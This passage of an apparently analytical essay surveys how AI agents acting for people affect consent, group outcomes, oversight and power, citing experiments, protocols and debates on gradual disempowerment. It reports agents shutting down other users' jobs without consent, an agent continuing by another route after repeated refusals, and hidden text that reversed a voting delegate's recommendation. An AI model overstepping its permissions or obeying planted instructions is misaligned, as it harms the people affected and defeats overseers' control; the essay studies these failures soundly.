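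Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used Chong's photographs. If so, the agent may have been doing exactly what its owner wanted. It could have passed every test of control by its principal and still have wronged Chong, because she wasn't its principal. The tests measure whether people control the agents that act for them, so they don't protect someone whose face or private life another person's agent uses.

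At a minimum, a platform should check that people like Chong agreed to appear, and let them have a profile removed quickly without opening an account or acquiring an agent. Linking an agent to an X account shows only that someone controls the account, not that the person in the profile consented. The people who matched with "June Wu" also had an interest in knowing the truth, because they or their agents were courting a woman who didn't know the profile existed.

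Anyone who matched with the student would also have been misled, though more mildly. He was a real person looking for a partner, but he hadn't written or approved the profile, and he hadn't chosen them. Correcting the profile afterwards may be enough for the student, but it doesn't help someone who has already spent an evening writing to him. A dating site could tell users whether a person has approved their own profile and whether the person or their agent made the match.

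## When every agent serves its user and the group does badly

The student on MoltMatch needed more control over his own agent. Other failures come from what many agents do at once, and would remain even if everyone had perfect control over their own agent. Drivers in a traffic jam each control their own car, but none of them can clear the road. A person has individual control if she can change what her own agent does, and a group has collective control if it has some way to change the joint result when all its members would prefer a different one.

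### Fifty agents and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two identical roads for their commute. A trip took 20 + 80n/N minutes, where n is the number of commuters on the chosen road and N is the total number of commuters. If they split evenly, everyone would take 60 minutes, and if they all chose the same road, everyone would take 100.

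Fifty agents, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini, chose a road each day for 60 days. Each could see its own road choices and travel times from the past five days. In most runs, all 50 also received the same daily message. Ezaki and colleagues later gave two of the messages to groups of 20 people, who earned more for shorter trips.

| Daily message | Average trip, 50 agents | Average trip, groups of 20 people |
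|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Not tested |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | 62 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 minutes | Not tested |
| The tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes | 62 minutes |

The one-sentence warning led about 96% of the agents to choose the same road. Suppose Road A is full and Road B is nearly empty. The message recommends B but warns that other drivers will probably switch to it. An agent that takes the warning seriously stays on A to avoid the rush. Because the agents share a model and read the same message, nearly all of them stay on A, so there is no rush to B, and they get the same message the next day. Ezaki and colleagues continued the runs to 100 days, and the pattern persisted in all ten groups.

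The agents also served their own users badly. When 47 of them were on one road, their trips took about 95 minutes, and any one of them could have cut its trip to 26 minutes by switching alone. A user who noticed could have saved that time by telling her agent to follow the tip. But if all 50 users had done the same, their agents would all have been on the same road and taken 100 minutes. Something similar happened without any message, when nearly every agent switched roads every morning and the jam moved with them. The group needed about half its agents on each road, and a user who commands only one agent can't arrange that.

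The person who writes the daily message has far more power over the result. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with yesterday's travel times halfway through some runs, the agents first rushed to the other road, but within about 20 days their trips averaged around 70 minutes. Warning only some agents shortened trips further. In groups of 20, trips took 65 minutes when five agents got the warning and the rest got travel times, 71 when nobody got the warning, and 95 when everyone did.

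Good news can also cause crowding. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. Once the agents learned that the larger service was working again, all nine chose it in each of 24 runs with a Claude Haiku model, so three jobs failed while the smaller service went unused. *Adaptive Load Balancing* reported the same problem in 1995 with simple learning programs, which did worse when they shared their data because they all sent their work to the same lightly used machines.

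### Other models, and people

How bad the jam gets depends on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash more likely to avoid the recommended road, but it added only about 3 minutes to Haiku's trips and 5 to Gemini's, and neither model's agents settled on a single road. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before choosing, trips under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes instead of about 92. A newer model doesn't necessarily do better. With its default reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna jammed one road even when it received the tip without the warning. The instructions also told every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip.

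People stayed close to an even split, possibly because some usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it. Most kept to their habit throughout the session, and on average people followed the recommendation about half the time. Nearly all the GPT agents followed it less than a tenth of the time when it came with the warning.

In 24 further groups of 20, people shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning. With five agents in a group, people and agents both averaged about 61 minutes. With ten agents, people averaged 57 minutes and agents 67. With 15 agents, the five people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. The people had learned to take the road that the agents avoided.

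Nobody was relying on these agents to get to work, so the experiment doesn't show that real users would lose out. If real users did lose out, the first few to delegate would lose almost nothing, and their good results might persuade others to delegate too. The harm would appear only once many people had similar agents, and it would fall on those who had delegated. The people in this experiment gained because the agents left them an empty road, whereas players in the chip-trading game who didn't use the delegate may have gained because it offered better trades to everyone.

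### When selfishness pays

Agents can also leave a group worse off while doing exactly what their users want. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied three games in which each player does better by being selfish but everyone does worse if all of them are. In the simplest game, each player has one token and either keeps it or puts it into a pot. The game doubles the pot and shares it equally, so a player receives

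payoff = 2c/n + 1 if she kept her token, or 2c/n if she did not

where n is the number of players and c is the number who contributed. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 2 tokens, and if nobody does, each has 1. But a player who contributes gets back only 2/n of her own token. That is half a token in a group of four and about 0.03 of one in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues had three small models write strategies for these games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who compared results with one another and tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone who had done better. The table shows how well the groups were doing after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

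| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared pot | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes contributions from half the group | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents. These agents would pass the tests of authorisation, fidelity and correction, since they do what their users asked and the users can change their instructions at any time. But a user has no reason to change them, because a public-spirited agent would leave her worse off, so better individual control wouldn't help these users.

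The simulated users cared only about their scores, and their agents couldn't talk, build reputations or punish anyone. Real communities use all of these to protect shared resources. The strength of the effect also depended on how readily users copied one another, although larger groups did worse in every version. The simulation is therefore best read as a warning about what happens when people deploy agents without such arrangements, and many agents now interact without them.

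### One agent for everyone

One remedy is to have a single agent act for the whole group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such an agent, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers wanted their fixes added to a product before a release, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups planned a food order or a trip.

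The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, followed by the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value of the work completed as a share of the maximum possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

| Setting | Coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best fix |
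|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Software release | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | 95%, 92% |

In the fourth setting, one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator respected it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents failed for different reasons in each setting. Many of the agents sharing the computing budget never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16, so most people in the larger groups had an agent with no influence. At the clinic, Opus 5 often had all the facts about a patient but booked a later day to avoid moving someone's routine appointment.

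For food orders and trips, the agent often placed the order before it had read the request. It had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but the request was in its context before it ordered in only 47 to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases, blocking the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns respected the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the block.

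### What people give up by sharing an agent

The food orders suggest that a shared agent can produce better results for the group without giving each person less control. The person who wanted only a side dish was more likely to get it through the coordinator than through her own agent. In 65 to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, although Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish that these changes caused the teams' worse results.

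The computing budget is a harder case because there wasn't enough for everyone, so a coordinator had to decide whose jobs to drop. The coordinator's score depended on the value the researchers had assigned to each job. A high score therefore doesn't show that a person whose job was dropped would accept the decision, and she had no agent of her own to object. Real users would also have a reason to exaggerate their deadlines if one coordinator were dividing a budget among them.

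Separate agents didn't reliably protect people either. Agents built on OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those built on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group's total can improve because one person's agent overruled another person.

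The best fixes let people keep their own agents but gave all the agents a common rule or a leader. At the clinic, the most important rule was to book every urgent patient for the same day without offering an alternative. For the computing budget, an extra agent with no jobs of its own directed the others according to the value of their work. People may also find these arrangements easier to accept than a coordinator. In Anthis and colleagues' budget experiment, people were more satisfied when agents represented them than when a single model wrote the budget.

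Someone still has to write the common rule. Almost everyone would agree that a clinic should see urgent patients first, but a town's residents may disagree about whether deliveries, buses or pharmacy drop-offs should have priority on a narrow street. If all the residents' agents have to follow one rule, a resident's power to instruct her own agent matters less than her say over the rule. A leader or coordinator agent can give a group collective control only if the group's members can change its instructions.

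### Could the loss become permanent?

Ezaki and colleagues could end a traffic jam by changing a message, but other researchers worry about a loss of control that nobody could reverse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment and contrast it with scenarios in which an AI suddenly seizes power.

They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people control them through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy. These systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes and produce ideas, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably well off. If AI does this work more cheaply, companies and governments that keep using people will fall behind those that don't. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, but together the replacements end the systems' dependence on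 people. Losses in one area can then speed up losses in another, as when people with less economic power also lose political influence.

For this to happen, AI must be able to replace most human work, competition must put anyone who holds back at a disadvantage, and laws and votes must be too weak to protect people once nobody needs their labour. The argument doesn't require any AI to want power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of bargaining, in which an AI's gains from trading with people shrink to nothing as it stops depending on them. One important exception is that people would keep their position if laws remained binding after they lost their bargaining power.

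Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing loyal AI representatives for everyone, but Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that they would help only a little, because companies and states would have agents too. A large company can already afford better lawyers than a person suing it, but the person still has a chance of outsmarting the company because both sides rely on human brains. That chance would shrink if the person's cheap model faced the company's most expensive one. In Project Deal, stronger models got better prices than weaker ones, which is a small version of this gap. A company can also design its agents to work together, whereas millions of personal agents would have different goals. Kulveit concludes that people would need institutions, and probably a state, committed to protecting their power.

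*Worse Together* gives this second point some support. It found that separate users' agents coordinated badly even when they could talk to each other. But the agents did much better with a leader or a few common rules, so the disadvantage may not be permanent. Residents could, for example, form something like a trade union for their agents.

### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the research organisation RAND, propose a way to measure this kind of loss using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing with one another, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large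 the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

Suppose a five-member town council decides by majority vote and replaces its human members with AI systems one at a time. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

| AI members | All-human majorities of three | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
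| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

People lose control unevenly, even though they lose one seat at a time. The first replacement leaves them with four of the five seats but removes six of the ten possible all-human majorities of three. After the second, people can decide without an AI's vote only if all three agree. After the third, the AI members can decide without any human's vote.

Moon and Boudreaux call replacing human members "disenfranchisement" and adding AI members "AI enfranchisement". A third route, agenda control, wouldn't appear in the table. If an AI chose which proposals the council saw, all five members could be human and all ten majorities could remain, but the resident's exception for drop-offs might never come up for a vote. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest route, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left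 out.

The count can also overstate a loss. If a councillor sends an AI representative that follows her wishes and that she can overrule, she hasn't lost her vote, even though software casts it. The measures need to distinguish an AI that acts under someone's control from one that decides for itself. In the model's formal end state, one minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a single human dictator, so the end state describes concentrated power, which AI doesn't necessarily hold.

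Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover their power. AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive. Acemoglu et al. (2026) use an economic model to show how the skills could disappear. People who get good personal advice from AI have less reason to learn things for themselves, but their learning also maintains the knowledge everyone shares. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on learning, that shared knowledge eventually vanishes. In this model, moderately accurate advice can leave people better off than very accurate advice.

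Dependence alone wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people would also have to lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. A town that relied on agents for all its consultations could still go back to public meetings if it kept the legal power to call them and still had people who knew how to run them.

### The case against gradual disempowerment

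*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, objects that people could lose their wages and still keep their wealth, because they would own companies, land and computers and could tax whatever AI earned. If developers had learned to make AI reliably follow human intentions, the people running the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them when they were about to lose power. The critique therefore argues that power will probably become concentrated in a few people's hands, and that everyone losing it is much less likely.

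That is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But the resident would have no more say over her street if a few company owners controlled everything than if nobody did.

The critique also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, since a well-designed AI might be less selfish and more competent than the politicians it replaced. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly suggests that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. This is plausible for someone who mainly wants clean water and reliable buses, but less so for someone who wants to help govern her town, because part of what she wants is to make decisions.

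Others doubt that people would let it happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow a society's slide towards disaster, such as protests, new political movements or refusal to use the technology. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond. These are good reasons to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. But people have to notice a problem before they can oppose it, and in Willis and colleagues' simulation, large groups reached a bad result even though users tended to copy people who were doing better than they were.

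People already live with markets and institutions that no one controls. Nobody sets the price of bread, most voters never change the result of an election, and large companies have long had more influence than their customers. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves, and that this assumption needs checking first. If institutions already serve people badly, AI might only continue an old trend.

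The objection is right that it isn't necessarily a disaster when no one person is in control. Nobody controls the price of bread, but a baker who charges too much loses customers, workers can strike, and voters can change competition law. These pressures work because bakers need customers, employers need workers and governments need votes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken several of these pressures at once. Whether it does will depend partly on which powers people keep when they delegate. A resident whose agent shops for her can still switch to another seller, but she may have no real alternative if the same few companies supply the agents for buyers, sellers and voters.

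## Permissions, review and records for the person represented

A person can keep some control over an agent that acts for her if the platform lets her, for example, set limits before it acts, answer its questions while it works, or inspect and undo what it did. Advance limits are especially detailed in online shopping because shops and banks need proof that a customer agreed to pay.

### Signed limits

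Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent buy things without giving it unrestricted use of its user's card. The user grants permission through digitally signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers paying for it. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has separate procedures for when the user is present at the purchase and when the user is absent.

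AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps when the user is present:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a copy of the final order.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code and not on a language model.
3. The user reads the mandates there and confirms who she is, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them with her digital key.
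4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds her card details, which checks it and issues a token for the payment.
5. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the mandate matches the order and takes the payment, and the agent receives signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a code calculated from the shop's signed order, so if anyone changes the order after she approves it, they no longer match it. Other kinds of approval can lack this protection. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which a user approves one action and a different one follows.

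A user who will be absent signs open mandates in advance. These set limits instead of approving a particular order, and they name the agent's digital key so that no other program can use them. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs closed mandates for that order with its key and sends them with the open mandates. The shop and the company that holds the user's card details check the order against her limits. Either can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings her back to approve the purchase herself.

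AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, including price, shops, date, total budget and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. In its example, a user lets an agent spend up to $200 at one shop within the next hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment of $199. The payment is within the user's limits, but the mandate can't show whether $199 was a good price.

Mandates are therefore strong evidence that the user authorised the agent to act, but weak evidence that the agent understood what she wanted. The agent works out her wishes and drafts the limits, and the specification doesn't set out how it should do this. If she misses a mistake on the screen, she will sign it. A mandate for one snowboard under $100 would have let the agent in Project Deal buy the second snowboard. In one version of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs with its own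 key instead of the user's, so the signature shows only that the company vouches for her consent. That won't help her much in a dispute with the company.

Limits on topic are harder to enforce than limits on money. The protocol requires ordinary code to check every limit, so the result doesn't depend on how a language model interprets the limit. Code can easily compare $199 with $200. It could also enforce the resident's limit "vote only on street and parking questions until the end of the year" if someone had labelled every question by topic. But her support for the closure depends on whether a car can still stop at the pharmacy, and a person or a language model would have to read the proposal to find out.

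An agent can also obey a limit and still do more than its user intended. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were given but went beyond the task. One participant refused an agent's requests several times, but it continued by another route, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the boundary.

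Users will depend on others to decide which limits the software offers. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving the protocol to an industry association that sets open standards. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing the payment rules.

### When an agent should ask

No set of limits covers everything, so an agent also needs a rule for when to interrupt. The simplest compares the expected loss from a mistake with the cost of a question. If p is the chance that the agent has misread the person, L is the loss if it has, and c is the cost of interrupting her, the agent should ask when

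p × L > c

Suppose a mistake would cost the person represented $40, and interrupting her to ask would cost her $1 worth of time and annoyance. If the chance that the agent has misread her is 10%, the expected loss from going ahead is $4, so the agent should ask. At 1%, the expected loss is 40 cents, so it should go ahead. The expected loss equals the cost of interrupting her when the chance is 2.5%.

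In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a fuller version in which the agent estimates how much the user's answer to a question would improve its decision and weighs this against the user's effort. In tests that included booking flights and shopping online, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules.

The loss also depends on whether she can undo a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that accounts for this, and it did better than the alternatives tested while asking fewer questions. If the resident can return a $40 purchase for $5 worth of trouble, a 10% chance of error costs her only 50 cents on average, and the agent should buy it without asking. But this works only if she notices the mistake, which the owner of the broken bike in Project Deal could not do.

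The simple rule has a larger gap when an agent applies it to one act at a time. If the agent performs a thousand acts without asking, each with a 1% chance of error, the expected loss is

1,000 × 0.01 × $40 = $400

If the mistakes are independent, staying silent is still the right choice. About ten acts will go wrong and she will lose roughly $400, while asking a thousand questions would cost $1,000.

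But suppose all thousand acts rest on one belief about her, such as that she doesn't mind a longer walk to the shops, and that belief has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected loss is still $400, but she now has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $40,000. One question, costing $1, could remove the risk. An agent that considers each act separately never asks it, because the expected loss from any single act is at most 40 cents, less than the cost of asking.

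The agent should therefore add up everything that depends on a belief before deciding whether to check that belief. To do this, it would need to trace each act to the parts of the preference record that the act relies on. Low and colleagues' plan to split each Habermolt user's memory into separate entries would make this possible.

All these calculations rely on the agent's own estimate of p, and Fell's energy agents were poor at showing doubt. An agent that puts its chance of error at 1% when the true figure is 10% will never ask, and its expected loss over a thousand acts will be $4,000.

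The timing of a question also matters. Asking about the pharmacy is more useful before the agent has spent a week bargaining over a plan with no drop-offs. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that several theories predict such an effect, and cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their own work.

### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults, who were asked how much of a task they would hand to an AI that could do all of it. The survey covered 45 uses of AI in nine areas of life, and each person considered one use from each area. All of them had used AI before, and 62% had a positive view of it.

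Respondents chose complete delegation in 15% of answers and no delegation in 16%. On a scale from 0 (delegating none of the task) to 4 (delegating all of it), the average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People trusted an AI agent working alone less than they trusted a human worker or a human and an AI agent working together.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person stays involved or makes the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming" them. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Far more asked for help or collaboration (66.2%) or for the AI to do the task itself (48.0%), and about a quarter asked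 for both.

The low figure gives little support to the idea that most people are asking to supervise their agents. The rest may still be unwilling to give up their veto, since the question was how they would like the AI to do the task, and people may not mention a power they take for granted. The answers were also about imagined agents, and none of the nine areas was voting or local politics.

### Approving without looking

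Programmers have been asked for permission more often than most people. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how closely people read the requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers do programming work in a test environment, where one request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

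This is close to testing control by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. The testers could veto every request, but this gave them very little control. They may have been less careful than usual because none of their own projects were at risk, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

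Reports of real damage suggest that people also stop checking requests because they are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, approval was automatic, for example because the user had turned the requests off. In 31, the request gave too little information, such as a script's name but not what the script would do to the user's files.

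An inattentive person may miss a mistake even when asked about it. If a question prevents the mistake only with probability q, the agent should ask when p × L × q > c. The simple rule assumes that q is 1. With a 10% chance of a $40 loss and the testers' 13.6% success rate, a question is worth 0.10 × $40 × 0.136, or about 54 cents, which is less than the $1 cost of interrupting. Each extra question can also lower q for later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds, and argues that asking more often can make a system less safe.

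People may pay more attention to questions about what they want done. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but users can also judge them against what they want. The resident can't answer "Do you still support the closure if cars can't stop at the pharmacy?" without thinking about her mother, so it is a better question than "Approve this vote?"

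An agent that learns from past approvals could make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to get on with the work. If the software is designed to treat repeated approval as trust and ask less often, a person could lose her say in later decisions because she was tired when she approved earlier ones.

Automated checks are a good alternative when nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. In the experiment with testers, people caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But residents disagree about whether to close a street, while hardly anyone wants a program to delete their work. An automated check would have to rely on the resident's preference record to detect a vote she wouldn't want, and it would miss whatever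 the record had left out.

Some people who stop approving requests still pay attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. They may have learned when to look. For workplaces, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting test errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break or a different task. A platform could also plant errors for private users, but it couldn't send someone to take over from a resident who missed them.

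### Records, identities and reversal

A log can show what an agent did. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for evidence of controls on agents in 63 public sources, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's actions. Only six clearly showed when someone could stop the agent, two showed how to repair a mistake, and one showed how to challenge what the agent had done.

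The sources aren't a representative sample, and a research paper has little reason to describe a complaints procedure, so companies may have controls that these sources don't mention. Still, the imbalance illustrates Shi and DiFranzo's main point, that a log is only evidence. Holding anyone answerable also requires a person or body that can question what happened and order a remedy. If the resident finds that her agent voted against the closure, she needs to know whether she can still change the vote and whom to ask.

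Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, describe a "traceability paradox", in which the detailed logs that make an agent accountable also amount to surveillance of its user. Voting makes this worse, since proof of how the resident's agent voted could help an employer pressure her or help someone buy her vote. The researchers suggest separate layers of records, with access depending on a person's role. The resident could then see her own agent's reasons, while an auditor would see error rates without names.

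Records also need to identify the agent. In Google's protocol, the agent's digital key ties each purchase to the agent that the user authorised. But a key can't show how many other agents the same person has. On Moltbook, one person could register thousands of agents, and giving each one a key wouldn't have made the votes fairer. A platform that counts votes also has to link agents to people, which raises the privacy problem again.

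How much a platform can undo depends on how many organisations are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. With each step, the organisation that deployed the agent can apply fewer of the controls itself.

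Project Deal belongs to the first situation, so Anthropic could in principle have cancelled any sale. Google's protocol belongs to the second, and its signed mandates and receipts give the companies shared evidence for settling a dispute. In the third, the open internet, an agent's owner may have nobody to ask. The framework is written for organisations, and a private person can do less than an organisation in all three situations.

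Some acts can't be undone. A shop can refund a purchase, but withdrawing a message is no use once a neighbour has read it. A vote is easy to change until the count and very hard to change afterwards, because other people begin to rely on the result. A waiting period between the agent's vote and the count would therefore help the resident more than a perfect log she received a week later.

### Warnings about wording

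A waiting period is most useful if the person represented knows which votes to check. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall suggests flagging recommendations that a small rewording would flip, which could help identify those votes. The text that reversed his own delegate's vote fabricated endorsements from large investors and was invisible to human readers, so he would have seen nothing wrong if he had checked the proposal himself.

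Such a warning could work by rewriting each proposal 20 times without changing what it would do, and having the delegate judge every version. The user would get no message if all 20 recommendations matched the original, but if eight differed, she would get a short message telling her that the delegate's answer depended on the phrasing and asking what she thought. Rewriting from the visible text would also remove any hidden instructions, so if the delegate said yes to the original and no to all 20 rewrites, that would be a strong sign of tampering.

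The warning measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can still be wrong. An agent that had never recorded the condition about the pharmacy might support the closure in all 20 versions. The method also depends on rewrites that don't change the substance, and another language model would probably write them. But the method doesn't rely on the agent's own report of its confidence, so it could detect some of the uncertainty that agents like Fell's fail to express.

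### Judging before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues argue that when an agent takes many small actions, people should do more of their overseeing before it starts, which they call anticipatory oversight. The principal writes a "normative agenda" containing rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must come back to her, and the agent acts within it. Afterwards, she reads the logs and the agent's explanations and revises the agenda for next time.

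This resembles the way managers delegate to employees, by setting goals beforehand and assessing the results. But an employee usually knows much of what the job is for, and a manager can ask her whether she understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think that with an AI agent, neither this background knowledge nor the answers to such questions can be relied on, so the principal has to write down aims that could be left unsaid with a person.

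In the example of the research leader whose agent turned away students, the agenda might rank mentoring above committee work and require the agent to consult her if it has declined more than three students in a week. The second rule would have alerted her to the pattern, but people tend to think of such rules after something has gone wrong.

The agenda can fail at four points, which Baum and colleagues call specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The leader might forget to mention mentoring when she specifies the agenda. In translation, the system might turn "put students first" into a friendlier way of saying no. The agent might have the right rule but not comply with it, or the leader might miss the pattern when she inspects the log. Each failure needs a different fix, and the last three can happen even if she wrote an excellent agenda.

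Anticipatory oversight requires the principal to know what she cares about before she sees the cases, put it into words, and return to read what happened. That suits a research leader with a busy agent and a professional duty to her students, but it is harder for the resident. In Chen and Zheng's study, people's stated priorities were a weak guide to what they rewarded in practice, so an agenda written in general terms might not reflect what she wants. She would probably find it easier to react to a dozen past proposals and have the agent draft rules from her answers, although she would then need to check the rules.

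### The attention that delegation was meant to save

One objection to all of these checks is that people delegate because they lack time. If the resident has to write an agenda, answer questions and read logs, she might as well vote herself. Habermolt's users have much less to do, and few ever revised an opinion.

The objection is right about checking everything. At 30 seconds each, a thousand acts would take more than eight hours to review. But she could read a random sample of 20 in ten minutes. If 10% of the acts were wrong, the sample would contain at least one mistake with probability

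1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If only 1% of the acts were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have about an 18% chance of including a mistake. A small sample will therefore usually miss rare, unrelated mistakes, but it is good at finding a misread preference that has affected a hundred acts. An agent misses this kind of repeated mistake when it decides separately for each act whether to ask the person.

This assumes she recognises a mistake when she sees one. If she noticed only 13.6% of them, as the testers did with the dangerous commands, her chance of catching any mistake in the first case would fall from 88% to about 24%. She would do better to write down her own answers to a few of the questions before looking at the agent's, even if that meant checking only five acts.

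The amount of checking should also depend on the stakes. Nobody needs to audit an agent that picks a restaurant. For a decision that could cut her mother off from the pharmacy, supervising the agent properly may take her nearly as long as voting herself, in which case she has little reason to delegate.

Residents could also share the work. If a hundred of them each checked five votes and pooled the results, they would have 500 checks, enough to reveal errors that mostly favour one side. They could instead pay someone to do it, as shareholders pay auditors. Either way, the platform would have to give them access to the votes and let them publish what they found.

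## Who owns the agents and what the law requires

Residents who want to audit their agents' votes need access to the platform's data. The company that owns the platform can grant that access and later withdraw it, and it can also rewrite the agents' instructions. One remedy is to give people agents that no platform owns. Another is to constrain the owner, either by law or by letting the people affected vote on how the system works.

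### Agents that answer to their users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect the companies that already dominate search, shopping and social media to supply most people's agents. They call these "platform agents" and argue that such agents will serve the companies' interests. Unlike a lawyer, who represents one side, an online marketplace goes between two sides, as a matchmaker does. But the marketplace also takes a cut and decides what the two sides may do. For example, eBay stops its users from swapping contact details.

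A shopper on a marketplace can compare prices elsewhere. If an agent did all her shopping, she would see only what it showed her, and it could favour sellers who paid its owner. She would also find it hard to switch agents, because a new one wouldn't have years of information about her.

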